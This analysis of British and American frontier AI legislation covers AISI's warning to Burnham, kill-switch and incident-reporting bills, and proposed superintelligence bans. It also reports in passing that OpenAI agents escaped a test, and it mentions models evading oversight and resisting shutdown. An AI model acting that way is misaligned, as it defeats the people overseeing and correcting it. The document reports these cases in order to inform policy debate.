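In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the law would come within the next year. It would make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas but no longer expected to do so before the summer. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle wanted a larger bill that also covered AI companies' use of copyrighted work. A new parliamentary session opened in spring 2026, but no bill appeared. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer that July and had not published one by early December.

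Ministers acknowledged the danger. In a 2025 letter about AISI, Kyle accepted that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that "we cannot afford to ignore them". Denial therefore doesn't explain the delay. There are four other explanations, and some are much better supported than others.

### Growth, Washington, copyright and lobbying

The best-documented explanation is economic growth. In January 2025 the government took up all 50 recommendations of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, in which Matt Clifford, later the Prime Minister's AI adviser, treated Britain's light regulation as an advantage over stricter countries. That November, in *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal and Boost Jobs, Growth*, Narayan (2025) told a Lords committee about steps to "drive growth, investment, and national renewal". These documents establish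 that growth was the government's priority, but they don't prove that ministers postponed the bill because of it, though ministers trying to attract investors have an obvious reason to delay an awkward bill.

It is plausible that ministers held back the AI bill to stay in line with Washington, but no minister has confirmed it, and the evidence rests on unnamed sources and timing. In February 2025 Labour sources told the *Guardian* that ministers were delaying the bill to align with Donald Trump's administration. The same month, Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Downing Street said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance, and denied that it was following the Americans. A year later Lord Rook, a Labour peer, told the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, of rumours that Britain's eagerness for a technology deal with the United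 States was weakening its ties with other countries. Narayan answered that America was a key ally but that he had just met ministers from India, Australia, France and Norway. The exchange is in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

Copyright did take up ministers' time. Beyond the Vote (2025) reports that in June 2025, after the long fight with the Lords over the Data (Use and Access) Bill, Kyle proposed a working group of MPs and peers on AI and copyright, run by his department. But only the newspaper's sources connected that dispute to the delay of the frontier bill. It is also an odd reason for delay, since ministers chose to combine the testing of frontier models with payment for novelists when they could have put them in separate bills.

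There is strong evidence that the industry had access to ministers, but only weak evidence that its lobbying had an effect. Industry has had hundreds of meetings with ministers, far more than campaigners have, and people move between government and industry. Clifford and Lord Booth-Smith, who had been Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street, both went to Anthropic. But one cannot tell from a log of meetings whether anyone asked a minister to drop the bill, and many of the meetings may have concerned data centres, public contracts or copyright. The companies also disagree about regulation, as MPs found at their October hearing. Lobbying may well have mattered most by getting ministers used to seeing AI as the industry does, which would leave no trace.

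### The ministers' case, and the replies

Narayan gave the fullest defence of the policy to the human rights committee in February 2026. He argued that the law, including data protection and equality law, applies whether a decision comes from AI or from an older statistical method, and that regulators are more effective when they address a specific harm rather than a general fear. He compared AI to the internet rather than to medicine, so he saw no need for a system of prior approval. He said regulators could check for compliance after release, while AISI examined the largest models beforehand and helped developers reduce the risks. Ministers would fill any gaps they found, as they were doing for chatbots that the Online Safety Act did not cover.

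Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block an AI system if they found serious risks in its design. Narayan could name only the legal conditions on automated decisions, and said that most other regimes assess compliance afterwards. She also pointed out that the Human Rights Act binds public authorities and not private companies. Assessing compliance afterwards suits a biased recruitment tool better than a failure too large to compensate for. Filling gaps one at a time also depends on somebody noticing them first. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, Dame Chi Onwurah reminded Narayan that an earlier Commons committee had asked in 2023 for an analysis of gaps in AI regulation. MPs drew up their own list of ten gaps in November 2026.

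A second argument is that cooperation with AI companies gets the government more than compulsion would. The best example is Mythos, which Anthropic let AISI test in April 2026. AISI found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, and ministers passed the warning on to British businesses, as Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses* recounts. A British law might not have achieved this, because Anthropic could have kept the model out of Britain. Companies also tell AISI things about their internal work that an inspector might not know to ask about.

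Critics answer that the companies can end this cooperation whenever they like, and Anthropic did so for Mythos 5.1 five months later. Cooperation can also be partial. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), the chair of the business committee complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A legal duty to share models would not have to replace the friendly relationship. Banks regularly talk informally to their supervisors, knowing that the supervisors could compel an answer.

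Another reason is investment. Narayan told MPs in July 2026 that the government's AI growth zones, where it speeds up planning and power connections for data centres, had attracted more than £28 billion of private money with almost no public financing. He had also negotiated for 100,000 of the specialised chips that AI systems run on. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), he presents these as the first rung of a "ladder of strategic leverage", in which Britain would secure enough foreign chips, then find more suppliers, and then build some things that other countries need. If a new law deterred investors at the first rung, Britain would never reach the third, and would have even less say over AI than it has now.

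No minister has published an estimate of how much investment a frontier law would deter. Many of the firms that build data centres don't train frontier models, so a law on the handful of companies Labour's manifesto referred to would barely affect them. Narayan himself told the human rights committee that people too often see a trade-off between innovation and safety. And the companies' leaders have begun to ask for binding rules. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the US government to have the power to halt development temporarily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But Amodei was asking for an American law, and companies that accept rules at home may still resent a second set from a much smaller market.

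The ministers' strongest argument is that British law can't reach most of the people it would need to regulate. Narayan said that America had 75% of the world's data centre capacity and that Britain "barely features on the table". He went further at Labour's conference in the autumn, claiming that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence because it lacked the power and data centres to build it and its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

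Lawyers quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) disputed the claim about copyright. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was overstating the position. A developer can train on material that it owns or has licensed, and one that copies without permission usually risks a civil lawsuit, which is not the same as a ban. Copyright also has no bearing on whether a model is safe, since a company that paid every author in full could still lose control of the one it built.

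Breese also describes how Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for copying its pictures to train an image generator, but dropped that part of the claim because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. The case shows the real difficulty, which is that developers can escape a law on training by training elsewhere. A law on what they sell to British customers would be harder to escape, and the government's own October amendment to the cyber security bill may apply to foreign developers whose models essential services use.

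Such a law might lead a company to stop supplying Britain. Liam Byrne said in July that the United States had already delayed British access to some advanced models, so the risk is real. A law on supply would also not cover a model that its developer keeps for internal use. This limited reach is a good reason to doubt that a British law could prevent a catastrophe by itself, but it does not justify going without compulsory incident reports from companies that do business in Britain.

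Waiting also carries risks. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and Starmer's adviser on AI, told The Star (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026) that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology moved compared with the institutions that have to respond to it.

### What changed under Burnham

Hints of a change emerged two weeks before Burnham became Prime Minister. On 8 July Byrne told Narayan that, according to the *Financial Times*, the incoming team was acutely concerned about an AI policy centred on the United States and marked by "unfettered tech boosterism". Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expected Burnham to struggle to balance domestic priorities against an increasingly tense international situation.

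Burnham began by breaking up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Peers used an urgent question to ask what would happen to AI and science policy (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Narayan kept the AI brief, gained the right to attend Cabinet, and now worked from both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Burnham later said that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister at that level and was extremely relieved that he had (LBC). According to the *Financial Times*, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July.

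The government's policy on legislation changed much less than its organisation. In September Burnham told his party conference that he would put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and that a new global code would follow. On 20 November, six days after the deadline, the government replied to the human rights committee, which had asked for an AI bill. Ministers stressed the continuing role of specialist regulators, much as Narayan had nine months earlier.

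### AISI's letter of 29 November

Nine days after that reply, AISI's directors wrote to Burnham that AI might outpace people's ability to control it. They drew on three years of AISI's own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent groups. According to a detailed summary in the business magazine Inc. Russia, Claude models did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was directing AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet seen a model developed without human involvement.

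The directors' concern applies even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and a mistake those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models. Companies also use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so a government that waits for the release learns about them late. The directors acknowledged that many of their figures are the developers' own estimates, and that shortages of computing power or training data might slow progress.

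This is a problem for the policy of regulating AI at the point of use, because the activity that worries AISI happens before anyone uses the AI. Yet AISI's own remedy, a set of voluntary standards, stayed within that policy. AISI planned to publish drafts within weeks on monitoring frontier models, openness about automated research and managing risk.

### Four principles for the G20

Burnham took the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of Commons select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister a few times a year. One of the questioners was Byrne, whose committee had just called for a law. Burnham told them that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He then set out four principles for an international agreement. Byrne said that they echoed his committee's report, and three of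 them do, but the committee wanted duties in British law, while Burnham was proposing principles for countries to agree on.

| Principle | What Burnham proposed | The nearest demand from Byrne's committee |
|---|---|---|
| Control | People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene | A regulator that can pause training and block a release |
| Transparency | Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | A legal duty to report incidents and near misses |
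| Independent verification | Outside experts, perhaps based inside the labs, check how developers manage risk | A legal right of access to models and safety evidence |
| AI for good | Developers maximise the benefits and keep models from bad actors | Stronger safeguards before anyone publishes a model's weights |

Some of Burnham's promises were definite. He would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. AISI would publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency, and offer its expertise to other governments. He wanted leaders to sign the "Manchester Compact" at their summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. He also accepted that the world could not wait until then to act (The Straits Times).

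He was much vaguer about a British law. When a member asked about an AI bill, he indicated that countries should agree common principles before Britain legislated further. He said that the cyber security bill let ministers add requirements, but admitted that it did not fully address the wider problems of AI. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), which reported the exchange, found no timetable for a bill. He did not promise to give AISI legal powers or to make developers hand over their models, and 10 Downing Street said only that he had "asked" the companies to be transparent and responsible.

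But Burnham had not ruled out a law. His office acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough as AI became more capable, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Conservative ministers had reached a similar position in February 2024. Burnham described the danger in far stronger terms than they had, but still gave no date for a law.

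Pressure for a law resumed almost at once. On 4 December, the chair of the Commons technology committee called for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten the encryption that protects the internet (PoliticsHome's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026)).

### Does a summit answer Parliament?

An international agreement would partly meet legislators' demands. They had asked for international action for years, from Lord Hunt's moratorium to Ben Lake's debate in November, and an agreement that included the United States and China would cover developers beyond the reach of British law. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had also just called for more international cooperation on testing new models. Britain could contribute through AISI, which has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, according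 to the Associated Press (2026).

If British legislation has to wait for a G20 agreement, as Burnham wants, any member can delay it by stalling the agreement, because the G20 works by consensus. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Byrne's committee had foreseen this problem and insisted that international talks must not hold up domestic safeguards. Some of its demands, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, don't need other countries' consent.

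Signing an agreement also does not put it into effect. Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first legally binding treaty on AI, in September 2024. It had still not ratified the convention when Sir Desmond Swayne asked about it in February 2026. Narayan saw no significant obstacle, but said that the work was extensive and that it was still an open question how far the duties would extend to private companies. The Manchester Compact may not be binding, in which case ministers would have even less to put into effect.

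Its legal form also affects Parliament's role. Before ratifying a treaty, the government must normally lay it before both Houses for 21 sitting days, and the Commons can vote to hold up ratification. A political declaration like the one signed at Bletchley needs no such step. Without a vote, ministers could negotiate the compact, sign it and decide how Britain would carry it out. The Cabinet committee will meet in private, and MPs will be able to question Burnham about the results but not amend them.

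Like Sunak before Bletchley, Burnham talked to the heads of the leading labs first. He spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and planned to call Altman. He told Byrne that such conversations were part of why he intervened, because even people in the labs had become worried. Consulting them is sensible, since they know more than anyone about what their models can do. But a British law would also bind them, and they heard from the Prime Minister before MPs did.

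For now, the turn to diplomacy leaves the main decisions with ministers. That could change quickly, because the government controls the Commons timetable and could introduce a short bill on model access and incident reporting while negotiating the rest abroad. Its reply to Byrne's committee, due in January, is when it will next have to say whether it plans to introduce such a bill.

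## How the United States Congress took up AI safety

By early December 2026, members of Congress had written many AI safety bills, but nobody could make both chambers vote on them, and none of the main ones had become law. In Britain, by contrast, Andy Burnham's government could put an AI bill before the Commons whenever it chose, but it had not published one.

### From hearings to bills

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist who often criticises the AI industry. Altman proposed a federal agency that would license models above a certain capability and could revoke those licences. Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses of AI. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

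The subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, took up the licensing idea. Their September 2023 framework, an outline for a bill, proposed that an independent body license the developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models and that people be able to sue over harm from AI.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, wanted to educate senators about AI before they legislated. Between September and December 2023 he held nine closed forums with company heads, researchers, unions and civil rights groups. At the first, he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. Senator Josh Hawley objected to hearing from the companies in private. The resulting roadmap, published in May 2024, recommended $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence but left any safety rules to committees.

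Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy for any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

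The bill required companies to take part in the tests but deferred the decision on what result a model had to achieve. The department would have had 360 days to recommend a permanent system. It would also have had to prepare options for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization" (Congress.wiki).

### The fight over state laws

Congress was also arguing about whether the states should regulate AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

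In 2025 Republican leaders put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill, which did not need the usual 60 votes in the Senate. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote showed little support for blocking state rules without federal ones to replace them. It is weaker evidence that senators wanted to regulate frontier AI, since some were mainly defending state laws that protect children or musicians. Supporters then tried to add preemption of state laws to the annual defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

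In December 2025 Donald Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barring states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. His officials also put pressure on Utah, a Republican state, where the legislator Doug Fiefia had written a bill that would make the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A Utah House committee passed the bill without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "unfixable", and it died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Four months later Fiefia won a primary against a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%, so his support for the bill had not ruined his standing with Republican voters.

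In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican and computer engineer, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would preempt state laws. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her (LawAI). Their 269-page draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models. In return, developers with revenues above $500 million would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo two outside audits a year.

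The draft drew opposition from left and right. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). In a joint letter, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that companies would use the clause to get state laws struck down in court. The Democrats leading a House commission on AI said the draft could not even serve as a basis for productive talks (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

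Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the clause in July, when they introduced the frontier safety part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. The new version would bar states from imposing new duties on developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting, but would still let states regulate how people use AI. It targeted the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In November, after the elections, Trahan published a revision that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

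Lawyers call the July version a ceiling and the November version a floor. If federal law required one audit a year and a state required two, a ceiling would cancel the state's rule, while a floor would leave it in place.

CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, a figure that depends on the group's own assumptions. A small firm that sells recruitment software nationwide can reasonably complain about a patchwork of 50 laws. But the FRONTIER Act would not have helped that firm, because the bill kept state laws on the use of AI. It would have spared a few very large developers from complying with state laws on catastrophic risk, though they can probably afford to comply.

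### The bills of summer 2026

The Hugging Face incident in July prompted a rush of new bills. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a framework for testing models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents.

Two days later the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Developers would have to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. The bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

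Lieu's AI kill switch bill might not have applied to the incident that came just before it. The bill covers systems offered to customers and excludes incidents during structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test, and one of the models was unreleased. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer to addressing the problem. It would give developers seven days to report a model that tried to evade oversight, or evidence that a model could speed up the development of more powerful AI. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases within 48 hours, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

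Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, noted that seven weeks from draft to bill was quick for Congress. Progress then slowed. The June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its sponsors split it into 11 bills. The science committee passed the bills assigned to it that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte told an industry conference (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was with a different committee, where he was still hoping for a hearing.

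### Four ways to regulate the frontier

By December, four bills differed clearly on how much control the government should have over AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had proposed the MONITOR Act, and Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. The comparison below of the last three draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

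| Bill | Regulator | What triggers the rules | Power to block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new cabinet-level agency | 10²⁵ training operations for a pause, dangerous traits for a ban | Permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until the agency has rules | No override in the sponsors' summary |
| FRONTIER Act | A new official in the Commerce Department | 10²⁶ training operations, with more duties for the biggest spenders | Temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent | Overrides weaker ones only, as revised |
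| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Releasing an advanced model | No release without approval | Stronger ones survive |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Deploying a model, even inside the company | The commerce secretary can refuse a release | Stronger ones survive |

The proposals also differ in their penalties. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, states that violating the ban could bring up to 20 years in prison for a person and the "corporate death penalty" for a company. The FRONTIER Act as introduced set fines of up to $1 million a day for most violations and up to $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order, with up to ten years in prison if the breach was wilful. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended things their models do to other people. The MONITOR Act's main sanction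 is refusing approval, which may matter more than a fine to a company with a finished model to sell.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is the most detailed. It applies when a model creates a present or impending risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The commerce secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 more days to decide. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. No court could intervene until the order became final, except to hear constitutional challenges (U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026)). This avoids the weakness of the British shutdown amendment, which might have let a system keep running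 while judges considered an appeal.

The Act's rules for ordinary oversight are less strict. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with both measured by size and probability. A company could therefore justify a substantial risk of disaster by promising enough medical progress. The official in charge could raise the Act's computing threshold but not lower it, although better methods may let developers build equally dangerous models with less computation. Hawley and Blumenthal would have let the energy secretary propose any new definition, but would have required Congress to approve it.

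The Act would also stop the president from restricting a frontier model by other means on the grounds that catastrophe is imminent. In June the Trump administration had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted the controls by the end of the month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of both parties demanded to know the legal basis. A single legal route with deadlines would protect companies against arbitrary orders, but would also leave the government with fewer options if the law had a gap.

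The proposals also differ on who would do the testing. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess the developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would license these bodies and the largest developers would hire them. The bodies would have to show that they were independent of the industry, and the government's auditors would report every year on whether they had remained so. The SAFE draft would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another federal proposal, argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch.

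Either arrangement needs a capable public body. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, criticizes the July text for creating the responsible official in a single line of its definitions and then giving that person 180 days to write all the main regulations. The proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined let developers release a model if the government missed its testing deadline, so models could have been released without government testing if the evaluator was understaffed.

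The ban bill would halt advanced development until its agency had rules in place. Of the other three, only the SAFE draft aims to control the pace of development. Its regulator could make companies set limits on how fast capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight, so it could in effect prohibit fully automated AI research. But most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. Wiblin, who presents a podcast on global problems and favours slowing AI down, thinks companies may fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. If he is right, the rule on automated research would take effect too late, although the secretary's emergency powers would apply almost immediately.

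### What the ban would cover

Sanders and Casar's bill would pause development of models that reach 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Two models that Meta published in 2024 illustrate this threshold, based on the same estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

- Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That makes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under two-thirds of the limit.
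- Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the limit.

The pause would thus cover new models no larger than one that anybody could download two years before the bill. That model would fall well below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶. Coverage also depends on the amount of training data, since the smaller model would have crossed the pause's threshold if Meta had trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. The estimate leaves out computation that developers use to refine a model after its main training run, which the FRONTIER Act expressly counts.

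The permanent ban depends on what a system can do. One definition of superintelligence covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A prosecutor might argue that the best current models already meet this definition. The other definition covers systems that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is closer to the danger-based test in Alex Sobel's British bill.

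The bill also prohibits "precursors", the provision that has drawn the most specific criticism. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen noted that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six listed traits. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors said in their press release that existing models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list. Schlangen argued that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw systems that the leading labs run today. He added that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

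This is a serious objection to the bill's drafting, though less so to its aim. The sponsors clearly expect existing systems to have dangerous abilities, because they want the new agency to supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown. That would be a sensible way to deal with a model already in use, but anyone who possesses one should not have to rely on the agency's goodwill to avoid a criminal charge. The bill would need a transition period or an exemption for systems whose dangerous abilities are being removed.

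In an interview released on 11 November, a week before Schlangen's article, Casar proposed a narrower measure, a "skinny bill" to stop recursive self-improvement until people had better control of the situation. He thought Republicans might support it. The bill would drop most of the disputed list, but it would not settle how much help from AI counts as automating research, which is the hardest part of the list to define.

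### The pressures on members

Safety groups have pushed members towards stricter rules, but they don't always back the bills that contain them. In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised her draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but opposed it because it would preempt state laws (Roll Call (2026)). That pressure probably helped persuade Trahan to change her proposed federal rules from a maximum to a minimum that states could exceed, although Democrats in Congress were making the same complaint and had just won a large majority when she announced the change.

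AI companies and their investors have spent money on elections as well as lobbying. They work partly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour a single national standard. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. A member who proposes a strict law must therefore consider that a super PAC may fund opposition to them at the next election, even if it never spends money in their district. Despite this spending, Congress did not preempt state AI laws in 2025 or 2026. Both sides are likely to spend much more in the 2028 presidential election, according to Irwin's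 reporting for Transformer.

AI companies no longer all resist regulation. In June, after Trump ordered only a voluntary review of new models, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory outside testing. By early November, Anthropic had sent members of Congress a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The bill would override some state laws and prevent every other federal agency from suspending a model.

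Amodei asked for more in his late November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted evaluators inside the labs, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

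In its simplest form, Sacks's charge is that big companies want rules their small rivals can't afford. That version doesn't fit Anthropic's framework well, because the duties would apply only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A wait between models would also hurt the leading developers most. The charge is stronger against the parts of the draft bill that limit government. Export controls had cut off public access to two of Anthropic's models in June, and the company would benefit directly from a law that made any federal agency go through the Commerce Department and a judge. Members of Congress can accept the company's safety proposals without accepting those limits.

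Schiff gave a reason for companies to want rules even without such advantages. He told a technology summit in October that there was "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary promises to work, since a company that slows down for safety may fall behind one that does not. Trump had preferred an agreement with the companies that he called "morally binding" (MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*). A law binding every large American developer would remove part of the problem Schiff described, but those developers would still face competition from China.

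The public favours regulation more clearly than Congress does. In an Annenberg survey from early 2026, 65% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Wiblin cites polls in which four in five respondents wanted AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development, and the share was almost as high among Republicans. Wiblin also cites polling in which 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly.

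It is less certain that voters will punish a member who does nothing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in a November NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the question combined two subjects, and a voter angry about a nearby data centre may have no view on superintelligence. Wiblin, who wants Congress to act, ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the swing against the Republicans. Opposition to data centres can still bring unusual allies together. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, have both campaigned against them.

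### The votes for a law

The Democrats won both chambers in November. From January they will hold at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, with a few results still open at the start of December, and 56 seats to 44 in the Senate. These majorities are easily enough to control the committees and pass a bill through the House, but other stages need Republican votes. The figures below assume that every member votes and no Democrat defects.

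| Stage | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Winning over four Republican senators seems achievable. Wiblin names Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn among those who have led calls for action. A veto is the greater obstacle, because Trump has repeatedly rejected binding AI rules. Overriding it would take a quarter of Senate Republicans and about 18% of House Republicans, plus one more Republican for each Democrat who voted no. The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 easily exceeded two-thirds, but senators only had to agree to reject a proposal.

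A weaker bill would attract more Republicans. Wiblin expects wide support for making companies protect model weights from theft, and perhaps for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and shutdown powers. He doubts that two-thirds of each chamber would yet vote to slow AI development. Congressional leaders could also attach AI provisions to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. That could fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, without a separate vote on AI.

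Congress can use some of its powers without Trump's signature. Committees can call company heads to testify under oath and subpoena documents, including test results that companies have chosen not to publish. Democrats have promised to investigate how companies disclose safety incidents. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and find out quickly what went wrong when an AI system fails.

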